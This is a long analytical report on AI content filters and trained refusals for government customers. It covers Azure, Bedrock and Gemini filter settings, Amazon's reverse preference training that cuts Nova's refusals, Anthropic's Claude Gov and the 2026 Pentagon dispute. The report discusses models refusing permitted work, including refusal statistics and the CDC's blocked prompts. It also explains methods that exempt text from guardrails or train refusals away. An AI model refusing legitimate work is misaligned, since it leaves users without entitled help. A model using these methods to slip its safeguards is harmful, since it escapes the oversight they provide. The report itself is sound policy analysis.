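Programmers can also tag part of a prompt so that a guardrail checks only that part. Amazon intends this for long prompts that include search results or earlier conversation, where only the user's latest question needs checking. If the analyst's tool tagged only the question, the input filter would not check the letters, however strict its settings. The output filter would still check the summary.

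### The June 2025 tiers

In June 2025 Amazon split its content filters and denied topics into two tiers. The existing version became Classic, which supports English, French and Spanish. The new Standard tier supports up to 60 languages and handles misspellings better, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). It also checks code for harmful text, including in comments and variable names. Topic definitions can be up to 1,000 characters long instead of 200, which should help agencies that need to write exceptions into them.

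Classic is unsuitable for an agency that reads intercepted messages in Russian or Arabic. It might miss a threat or block something harmless, and Amazon doesn't promise that it works outside the three languages it supports.

The Standard tier requires the customer to agree that Amazon may send text to other regions for checking. According to AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference*, Amazon sends GovCloud text only between the two GovCloud regions, which should ease the worry a government user would normally have. It is less clear whether the tier is available in both regions, because AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists only the western one.

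### GovCloud and the classified regions

Guardrails received approval at FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in GovCloud in May 2025, along with two Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025)). Before then, agencies bound by those standards had no approved guardrail to use. Guardrails aren't on AWS's list of ways Bedrock differs in GovCloud, so the settings are probably the same as in the commercial cloud.

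Amazon's guardrails may not work with OpenAI's GPT models in GovCloud. In June 2026 Amazon announced that these models had the same approvals there, along with OpenAI's open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and Nvidia's Nemotron. According to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), they all run on Mantle, a newer system for serving models. But guardrails don't work on calls to Mantle's own endpoint, the address applications use to reach a model. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* also lists GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 among the models that don't support guardrails, though Amazon's announcement doesn't specify which GPT versions it covers. According to AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints*, only the western of the two GovCloud regions has the Mantle endpoint.

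If an application attaches a guardrail to an unsupported model, the request fails with an error. A programmer in a hurry could easily fix the error by removing the guardrail. The proper solution is a separate command, ApplyGuardrail, which checks text without running a model. The application has to call it before sending the prompt and again before showing the answer.

OpenAI models in Azure Government therefore come with a filter that an agency needs permission to remove, while those on Bedrock come with no such filter. On some Bedrock versions, the agency's programmers have to do extra work to add one.

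Amazon has published little about its classified regions. Bedrock opened in the Top Secret cloud in early 2025, with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its only text-writing model. Guardrails seem to have been available from the start, but the relevant sentence in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* is missing punctuation, so "Guardrails" runs into the list of features planned for later. In November 2025 Bedrock opened in the Secret-level region with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, Amazon's Nova Lite and a model for search. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) doesn't mention guardrails in that region and tells customers to get in touch for details.

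### One guardrail for a whole agency

A large department may not want every office to set its own filters. In March 2025 Amazon let administrators require a particular guardrail through their access rules. Bedrock rejects any call that lacks that guardrail or uses a different one, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). Programmers still had to attach the guardrail to each application.

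Since April 2026, an organisation's central security team has been able to choose one guardrail in the main account and have Bedrock apply it automatically to every account under the main one. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), the feature is available in the GovCloud regions. Amazon also says in the announcement that Guardrails can block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images. That figure is a maximum, and Amazon doesn't describe the test behind it, so an agency can't assume it will get the same rate.

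Individual offices can add their own guardrails to the central one. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, says that if two guardrails set the same filter differently, the stricter setting applies. The central team saves its guardrail as a numbered version that the offices can't edit. The team can also set Bedrock to ignore tags that would exempt part of a prompt.

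If a department's headquarters enforces a medium violence filter on every account, an office that reads threatening letters can set its own guardrail to none, but Bedrock will still block the letters. The office would have to persuade headquarters to exempt it, which headquarters can do by applying the guardrail only to selected accounts. An agency can thus recreate the approval step that Microsoft requires, with its own security staff deciding instead of the vendor.

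The enforced guardrail may also make some models unusable. In the preview version, a model that didn't support guardrails returned an error when the central rule applied to it. Amazon hasn't made clear how enforcement works for models on the Mantle endpoint, where guardrails don't function, so a security team would need to test whether its rule covers them.

### Amazon's advice on blocked content

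Amazon Web Services (AWS) has written guidance for public-sector customers whose requests fail with messages such as "This content has been blocked by our content filters". AWS attributes these failures to the model's safety training, the developer's usage policy and Bedrock's abuse detection. It acknowledges that such safeguards can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, such as that of law enforcement analysts reviewing threats.

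The list omits the customer's own guardrail, even though it is the easiest cause to fix. An agency should check it first. The record behind the message will show whether a guardrail intervened.

Amazon recommends two steps. First, the agency asks its lawyers and compliance staff whether the developer's policy permits the intended use. Developers' policies differ on criminal justice, surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing, among other things. If the policy prohibits that use and the developer won't grant an exception, Amazon tells customers not to spend engineering time on that model.

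The second step is to test several permitted models on material similar to the agency's real work. Amazon suggests measuring how often each model completes the task, which subjects it declines, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. It also recommends checking the quality of the answers, since a model that never refuses may still write poor summaries. Agencies should repeat the tests when new versions come out, because developers change the models' safety training.

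Amazon doesn't suggest asking the developer to change a refusal. It treats a refusal as a property of the product, and the remedy is to pick another product. A threat-analysis office that gets refusals from Claude can send the same letters to Llama the same afternoon, provided that its agency has authorised both. It needs no permission from Anthropic or Amazon, and neither company has to learn why it switched. (For Amazon's own Nova models, approved customers can also have the refusals themselves adjusted.)

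On a platform with many models, training one model to refuse a task stops an agency only if every other suitable model also refuses, which limits any developer's power to refuse. The developers' policies are a stronger barrier where they agree, but Amazon's list of differences suggests that they often don't.

When a model refuses a request, customers with more sensitive data have fewer other models to try. GovCloud has models from several developers. At launch, the Secret region had two models that write text and the Top Secret region had one, so a Top Secret analyst whose request Claude refused had no other text model to try on Bedrock. Amazon promised more models in its classified regions, but two or three models still give customers much less choice than the commercial catalogue.

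### Google's safety settings for Gemini

Google sells Gemini to cloud customers through a service long known as Vertex AI, which is now part of a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Its adjustable filters have four categories, which Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* defines as follows:

- Hate speech is negative or harmful comment about a person's identity.
- Harassment includes threats, intimidation and bullying of an individual.
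- Sexually explicit content includes references to sexual acts.
- Dangerous content promotes harmful goods, services or activities, or helps people get access to them.

None of the four categories covers violence as such. A neutral account of the checkpoint attack doesn't obviously fit any of them, but a summary that quotes a death threat could count as harassment.

These filters check only Gemini's answers, which Google Cloud lists as a limitation. Threatening letters in a prompt will therefore reach Gemini at any setting. If the filter then blocks the answer, the application gets an empty response with the reason "SAFETY".

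Google scores each answer on both the probability that it is harmful and the severity of the harm. Amazon and Microsoft each measure only one of these. Google converts each score, which runs from 0 to 1, to a rating of negligible, low, medium or high. By default, the programming interface blocks an answer when either rating reaches the customer's threshold. Customers can set it to use probability alone, and the settings page in Google's web console uses only probability.

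The thresholds are:

- **Low and above**, which blocks the most.
- **Medium and above.**
- **Only high.**
- **OFF**, which blocks nothing and returns no scores.
- **BLOCK_NONE**, which blocks nothing but returns the scores.

The strictest setting can block text that falls outside Google's own definition of harassment, which is abuse of "another individual". In Google's sample code, a user asks Gemini for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With every category set to block at low and above, the filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a medium score for both probability and severity.

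The default is OFF for Gemini 2.5 Flash and every later model. Google Cloud also describes the adjustable filters as off by default in a separate document on its defences. Another part of the settings page still labels medium and above as the default, probably a leftover from older models. To be certain, an agency can set the threshold explicitly in every request.

A customer doesn't need approval to leave Gemini's filters off, or to switch them off again after turning them on, but it then receives no scores. A customer that wants to stop the blocking and keep the scores, perhaps to watch for misuse by its own staff, may need permission to use a different setting, BLOCK_NONE. Google says this setting "isn't available to all users" but doesn't explain on its settings page who qualifies.

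Google can leave its filters off by default partly because it expects the model itself to respond safely. It tells customers that advanced models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash "are designed to generate safe responses even without filters". If Gemini refuses an agency's request with the filters off, the refusal therefore probably comes from the model's training, and changing the safety settings won't help.

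Google ties each version of its adjustable filters to a version of the model and does not update the filter after release. An agency that stays on the Gemini version it tested should therefore get the same filter behaviour next year. On Bedrock, the classifiers that a guardrail uses may change even if the agency does not change the guardrail.

### What Google's customers cannot switch off

Customers cannot adjust some of Google's filters. One blocks child sexual abuse material in prompts and answers. Another stops an answer that contains what Google calls "Sensitive Personally Identifiable Information".

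The personal-information filter could be a nuisance for government users, whose files are full of such data. An investigator who asks for a table of suspects with their identity numbers might get nothing back, and no administrator at the agency could change that. Google's settings page doesn't list which details count as sensitive, so the agency would have to find out by testing with invented records. The application can recognise the cause because the response gives "SPII" as the reason the answer stopped.

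A separate check for long passages copied from existing works can also stop an answer. Google offers a free jailbreak detector for prompts, which is off by default.

Google also monitors for abuse. Its staff may examine flagged prompts and contact the customer, and Google can suspend a customer for serious or repeated abuse. Customers can ask to opt out of prompt logging, according to Google Cloud. In 2025 Google exempted customers who pay by invoice, which probably included many large agencies. For models from other developers that Google designates "Advanced AI", however, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and Google Cloud warns that opting out may not be possible.

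### Model Armor

Customers who want more filtering can buy Model Armor, a Google service that screens prompts before they reach Gemini and answers before they reach the application. This covers the gap left by the free filters. Model Armor checks for harmful content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, malicious software and sensitive data. It can also work with models on other companies' clouds.

Model Armor's thresholds, like Amazon's, are based on confidence. A filter set to "high" reacts only to text rated with high confidence as, for example, hateful, while one set to "low and above" reacts at any confidence level. The customer saves these settings as a template, and Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that an application can use a different template for each request.

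An administrator can also define **floor settings**, the minimum levels of protection that every new or changed template must meet (Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*). They serve much the same purpose as Amazon's enforced guardrails, letting a central office set the minimum filtering while its programmers choose any stricter settings.

Google's settings page and safety overview don't describe separate rules for government customers or for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An agency shouldn't assume that the commercial defaults apply in either case. Google's 2026 contract with the Pentagon, for example, has its own terms on filters.

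### The three platforms compared

The table shows the published terms for ordinary customers in 2026. The model's trained refusals stay in place in every case, and a developer's own classifiers may too.

| | Default state | Who may switch filters off | Approval needed | What the customer cannot switch off alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** (Azure) | On, blocking medium and high severity | The customer's administrator, once Microsoft has approved | Yes, to turn filters partly or fully off; no, to block only high severity | The last level of filtering (high severity) and abuse monitoring, which have separate applications |
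| **Amazon** (Bedrock) | No guardrail until the customer attaches one | The customer's administrators or programmers, unless a central team enforces a guardrail | None from Amazon | Abuse detection, including the check for child sexual abuse images |
| **Google** (Gemini) | Adjustable filters off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models | The customer's programmers, in each request, unless the agency enforces Model Armor | None for OFF; BLOCK_NONE is restricted | Filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information; abuse monitoring, where it applies, without an opt-out from Google |

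## 2024 to 2026: Government model versions and refusals adjusted for approved customers

An agency can run a model with no adjustable filter on Bedrock or Gemini, and can apply to do the same on Azure, but the model's trained refusals stay in its weights. AWS's *Teaching models to forget* warns customers that rewording a request can't by itself overcome the refusals that Amazon trains into Nova, its own family of models. Amazon's advice on this is inconsistent, since AWS's *Responsible use*, a guide to the first Nova models, recommends rewording as the way to deal with blocked requests.

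A customer that wanted fewer refusals without switching models therefore needed the developer's help. Anthropic made separate versions of Claude for national security agencies. Amazon made an add-on that approved customers can attach to Nova.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed such help in 2025. It was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The court doesn't describe the prompts or the fix. Anthropic now runs classifiers that can block requests in some fields, including life sciences, so a classifier may have caused the CDC's refusals.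 If so, Anthropic could have solved the problem without changing the model.

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic changed its written rules before it announced any change to its models. In 2024 it made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in AWS GovCloud and in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* also introduced contractual exceptions to the usage policy for carefully selected agencies.

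Those agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic gave the examples of combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. Its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons still applied.

The exceptions removed only a contractual barrier. Anthropic didn't mention any change to the two models, so an agency with written permission to analyse a sabotage campaign probably still had a Claude trained for the general public. That model might refuse to assess the saboteurs' plans even though the contract allowed it.

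The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. An agency therefore couldn't assume that its exception would carry over to a more capable Claude model.

The permissions later widened. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, as well as intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout and were central to Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in early 2026.

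Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now has a standing clause on government contracts that lets the company fit its restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. The clause sets no other test and doesn't name the agencies that qualify.

A police department without such a contract has to follow the general policy, which forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate or arrest. The policy also forbids tracking people without their consent, including monitoring in law enforcement investigations. An analyst who asks for a summary of threatening letters is probably complying. Asking which writer to investigate first would break the rules, though the model might well answer.

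Anthropic also runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and life sciences that give approved users "adjusted safeguards". The adjustments apply to the real-time classifiers around Claude. Anthropic doesn't say that approved users get a differently trained model, so Claude could still refuse a verified security team's request because of its training.

### Claude Gov

On June 6, 2025, Anthropic announced a set of models called Claude Gov, available only to national security customers who work in classified environments. Agencies were already using them. The Pentagon got Claude Gov in March through Anthropic's partner platforms. One partner, the software contractor Palantir, built Claude into its customers' work on classified networks, according to Anthropic.

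Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) mostly lists improvements in skill, such as a better grasp of defence documents, important languages and cybersecurity data. It also says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic doesn't explain why ordinary Claude refused such material. A likely reason is that a model trained for civilians may treat a page marked "Secret" as a leak. In a civilian conversation it almost certainly is one, but such markings are routine on a Secret network.

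Nine months later, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) described a broader change. According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less likely to refuse several kinds of request that would be off limits to civilians, including those involving military operations, threat analysis and classified documents. Anthropic may have loosened later versions further, or it may only have described the same models more fully. It was suing a government that accused it of obstructing the military, so it had a reason to stress how permissive its models were.

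The complaint mentions a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks. Anthropic hasn't described that extra training in the complaint or the announcement.

Claude Gov differs from the commercial model in more than its refusals. The court described the differences in its list of undisputed facts, which is based largely on evidence from Anthropic that the government didn't rebut.

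| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present, but less frequent for classified documents, military operations and threat analysis |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, but can't intervene |
| Usage policy | General restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

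Anthropic can't see the risk scores. The monitoring on Claude Gov can't stop anything, so the model's refusals are the only one of these three layers that can block a request.

Refusals don't seem to reliably enforce Anthropic's usage policy. A request to match a list of names against phone records, for example, could be part of an authorised foreign investigation or of mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy a purely contractual limit and found that Anthropic can't enforce it technologically.

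Changing a refusal on a classified network is also slow, because Anthropic can't alter a model that is already running there. The company has to train a full replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon then test before anyone may use it in operations. An agency that wants a refusal removed may therefore have to wait for the next release.

### What Anthropic published about Claude Gov's testing

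Anthropic said in its announcement that Claude Gov had gone through "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but it gave no results or refusal rates. An outsider therefore can't tell from "refuse less" how often Claude Gov declines classified documents, or how often the commercial model did.

It's also unclear what "the same" testing means for a model with a different purpose. A standard safety test might require Claude to refuse to help plan a military operation, for example, and a version of Claude Gov that works as its customers want would fail that item. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it changed the pass mark, dropped any such items or accepted a worse score.

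The Pentagon probably knows much more. Its evaluators and the cloud providers give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with baselines from other tests and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to feedback. The court's order describes the procedure but not the results.

Anthropic acknowledges in its complaint that it never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and that it didn't develop the Claude Gov models for that use.

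### Amazon Nova's adjustable settings

On October 21, 2025, Amazon announced that customers could adjust the content moderation settings of its Nova models to reduce unwanted refusals (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). The option is open to any organisation with an approved business use, not only to governments. Amazon's examples of customers who might need it include a media company that summarises scripts with mature language, a legal team that handles sensitive evidence, and a security team whose request for a sample phishing email for staff training is refused.

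Customers can have Nova's behaviour adjusted in four areas:

- Safety covers dangerous activities, weapons and controlled substances.
- Sensitive content includes profanity, nudity and bullying.
- Fairness concerns bias and culture.
- Security covers malware and other malicious content.

These descriptions don't mention violence or terrorism. Amazon's older guide lists physical violence and gore among the content that Nova moderates, and they most likely fall under the safety area. An office that reads death threats would still need to ask which area covers them before applying, because it might otherwise get approval for the wrong one.

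Some protections stay fixed whatever the customer's purpose. Amazon's examples are controls that prevent harm to children and preserve privacy, so there may be others. These controls could hinder legitimate government work, such as investigating child exploitation or compiling personal details about suspects, because the model might still refuse requests after Amazon has approved all four areas.

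To apply, a customer contacts its AWS account manager or opens a support case, and discusses with Amazon which areas to adjust. Like Microsoft, Amazon doesn't publish its approval criteria or name the agencies it has approved.

At launch the settings worked with two models, Nova Lite and Nova Pro, and only in US East (N. Virginia). That region is part of Amazon's commercial cloud, not GovCloud. Amazon's later instructions also use N. Virginia in their example and don't mention GovCloud or the classified regions. Nova Lite reached the Secret-level region in November 2025, but the adjustable settings may not have come with it, so the customers with the strongest case for fewer refusals may be unable to get them.

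In July 2026 Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line but keeping Nova 2 Lite, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. An agency that wants the settings for several years would be safer with Nova 2 Lite than with the two launch models.

### How Amazon reverses a refusal

In Nova's original preference training, Amazon marked a refusal as the better of two answers to a dangerous request. To undo this for an approved area, Amazon swaps the labels so that the model learns to prefer a useful reply over a refusal. Amazon calls this Reverse Direct Preference Optimization, after the standard form of preference training it reverses. An earlier method trained a model against refusing without showing it what to write instead. Amazon found that this method barely changed Nova, probably because its safety training was so strong.

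The reversed training produces a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra numbers that works alongside Nova's original weights and changes the model's answers without changing those weights. Amazon calls the result "unlearning", which is slightly misleading because the refusals are still in the original weights and the adapter counteracts them. A customer that stops using the adapter has ordinary Nova again.

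Amazon trains the adapter and shares it with the customer's account. The customer copies it, and it appears in Bedrock as a custom model with its own identifier. Programmers put that identifier in their calls and change nothing else in the application. An agency could give its malware analysts the adjusted model and keep ordinary Nova for its public chatbot.

Nova has its own filters, which run even if the customer hasn't attached one of the Bedrock guardrails that Amazon sells separately. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a document on the model's design and limits, explains that the service filters each prompt before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. If Amazon changed only the model, Nova might write the phishing sample and the output filter might then block it. Amazon therefore also resets the output filter to match the areas it has approved for that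 customer. Amazon doesn't mention resetting the prompt filter.

A single approval from Amazon loosens both a content filter and the model's own refusals, while Azure's approval for modified filtering covers only the filter.

The customer also takes on more responsibility. Amazon expects anyone who customises Nova 2 Lite to test the result and add suitable guardrails.

### Results on Nova 2 Lite

In 2026 Amazon published refusal rates for Nova 2 Lite with and without an adapter. Amazon calls them "deflection rates" and defines them as the share of prompts the model refuses to answer.

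| Test prompts | Ordinary model refused | Adjusted model refused | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team | 98.10% | 47% | 51.10 |
| Safety | 86.51% | 32.77% | 53.74 |
| Security | 91.61% | 45.73% | 45.88 |
| Sensitive content | 79.02% | 33.58% | 45.44 |
| Fairness | 51.84% | 23.83% | 28.01 |

These are large changes. On safety prompts, the share that the model answered rose from about 13% to 67%.

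The adapter did little damage to the model's general ability. The model's score fell from 94.12% to 92.57% on following instructions, from 86.40% to 85.20% on mathematics, and from 74.80% to 73% on writing Python code. An agency would be unlikely to notice losses of under two points in daily use.

An approved customer would still get many refusals. The adjusted model declined a third of the safety prompts and nearly half of the security prompts. If the phishing example is typical of the security set, a team that asked for ten training emails might get five or six. Amazon doesn't say how hard its test prompts were compared with customers' real requests, so the refusal rate in practice could be much lower.

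### Whether the adapter removes only excess refusals

AWS says the technique "reduces over-deflection while preserving model quality". Over-deflection means refusing requests that the model should answer. The table supports the claim about quality, but it doesn't show that the eliminated refusals were excessive.

The red-team figure is the hardest to reconcile with Amazon's reading. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually by prompting for harmful answers when the system is a language model. A model that refuses 98% of such prompts seems to be working properly. Amazon took that view of a similar result in December 2025, when it reported that Nova 2 Lite "correctly provides safe responses" to over 98% of 6,400 prompts written to elicit harmful responses on subjects such as self-harm and animal abuse.

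Amazon doesn't say whether the two figures come from the same prompts. Even if they don't, it's odd to count near-total resistance to hostile prompts as a success in one document and as part of the problem in another. With the adapter, Nova answered more than half of the red-team prompts, up from about one in fifty, and at least some of that increase is probably a loss of protection.

One milder explanation is that the model may have answered some hostile prompts without giving harmful help, for instance by correcting a false claim. Amazon's refusal rate wouldn't distinguish those answers from ones that complied. In Amazon's figures on bias, ordinary Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts that tried to solicit biased answers, but it refused only 51.84% of the fairness prompts in the later test. If the two sets of prompts are at all alike, these figures suggest that the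 model answered many such prompts harmlessly.

Amazon may also have drawn the red-team prompts from the areas it had unlocked. A government malware laboratory wants answers about malware, even to questions that would look hostile from anyone else. But the adjusted model is as likely to help a disgruntled employee who wants malware for private use as a colleague with an official task.

A fairer test of over-deflection would use two sets of prompts: legitimate requests from the kinds of customer Amazon approves, for which refusals should fall, and requests that even those customers have no legitimate reason to make, for which refusals should stay high. Amazon's five categories don't separate the two, and Amazon gives neither the number of prompts in each category nor examples.

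It also gives no refusal rates for the protections that stay fixed, or for areas that a customer chose not to adjust. AWS states that in those unadjusted areas the model "behaves identically to the base Nova model". That seems too strong, because the small drops in mathematics and coding suggest that the adapter slightly affects work unrelated to content moderation, though they could be noise. Before relying on the claim, an agency approved only for security should test whether the model's refusals about weapons have changed too.

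### Models that Amazon can and cannot adjust

Amazon can offer this because it owns Nova. It hosts Claude and GPT on Bedrock but didn't train them, and a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was made for. If Claude's training causes it to refuse an agency's request, Amazon can't adjust that behavior. The agency has to ask Anthropic (or OpenAI, for GPT) or use a different model.

Ordinary fine-tuning of Nova isn't meant to bypass the approval process. Amazon says its fine-tuning method minimises changes to the model's safety protections, so an agency that trains Nova on its own reports should get a model with better knowledge of the subject that refuses much as before. Customers who want more control can use Nova Forge, a service for building a new model on top of Nova. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) lists a toolkit for custom safety guardrails among the service's features. Nova Forge,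 too, was available only in N. Virginia at launch.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights they publish. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office work that customers can download, run on their own hardware and customise with their own data. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) presents this as offering control and flexibility and doesn't discuss refusals. But an agency with the necessary hardware and engineers could retrain Ergo to change what it refuses, on a network Amazon can't access and without needing the company's approval.

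## January to March 2026: The dispute over who controls the safeguards

Before 2026, an agency that wanted a cloud-hosted model to refuse less had to apply to the platform, persuade the developer or switch models. In January 2026 the Pentagon began writing the access it wanted into its contracts. By early March it had broken with Anthropic over the wording and signed with OpenAI.

### The "any lawful use" requirement

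On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. Under that standard, the government may use a model for whatever the law permits, and the supplier can't add its own prohibitions.

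Hegseth targeted the usage policy and didn't mention content filters or trained refusals. He came closest when he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. That might cover a refusal to discuss a political subject, but hardly a refusal to help plan an air strike. A supplier could therefore accept "any lawful use" and still deliver a model that declines many lawful requests. The Pentagon could reply that a right to use a model is of little use if the model won't do the work, but the phrase alone doesn't settle that dispute.

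Other parts of the memorandum put indirect pressure on the technical safeguards. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for future purchases. A developer with a separate government version, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, would have to train it and get it through testing in that time. He also told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

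### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's argument was more about authority than technology. Hegseth wrote in February that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argued on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't be sure what it will be able to do if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

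A meeting in December 2025 shows why this worried the Pentagon. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander who has to call a company during an attack could reasonably regard that as a veto, even if the company is likely to agree.

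The talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, had begun in fall 2025. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human oversight.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the job, given how serious a mistake would be. He told the Pentagon that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. Anthropic also defended them on ethical grounds, saying that dropping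 them would contradict its "deeply held values".

The surveillance limit is harder to reconcile with "any lawful use" than the weapons limit, because Anthropic argued that some harmful surveillance may be lawful. The Pentagon could answer that Congress, not a software supplier, should close any gap in the law. On weapons, the Pentagon could say that it tests its own systems and can judge for itself whether Claude is ready.

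Both limits existed only in the contract, so dropping them would not by itself have changed any of the model's answers. Anthropic would have lost its contractual grounds for objecting if it learned of a use they had prohibited.

### The designation and the August ruling

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

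The Pentagon justified this in a four-page memorandum by Michael, which relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacks the access to do this to a deployed model, and the government did not dispute the evidence.

The government's lawyers then turned to the next version of the model. They argued that Anthropic could "surreptitiously" change how the model behaves before delivering it, to suit the company's own moral and policy views.

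That argument describes trained refusals fairly well, apart from the word "surreptitiously". Whoever trains a model influences what it will decline, and the customer can't learn what that is by reading the weights. In its briefs, the government also repeatedly cited the Claude refusals that the CDC ran into in 2025. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed to the Pentagon's own testing of each new Claude model. The government offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate, and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

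The court made the stronger argument about Anthropic, because the same worry applies to whichever model replaces Claude. It's less clear that testing solves the general problem, because a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances might not show up until someone needs an answer in them.

On August 27, 2026, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. It also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which covers adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system. Congress had covert acts in mind, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a negotiation. The court left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

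### The second designation

The August ruling did not return Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain. Hegseth had also acted under a separate procurement security law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains, and Anthropic had to challenge that decision in a different court. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision 2–1. The majority found that the department "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

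At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If unpredictability alone justified the supply-risk label, the label would apply to every frontier model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in September, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice.

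Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court rehears it and changes the result, a developer that insists on its own limits risks being excluded from defence work, including as a subcontractor.

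### OpenAI's agreement of February 27

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon covering classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI published an account of it the next day and added new contract language on March 2.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) combines contract excerpts with the company's description of the deal. The commitments in the two differ considerably.

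| Subject | Contract language that OpenAI quotes | OpenAI's commentary |
|---|---|---|
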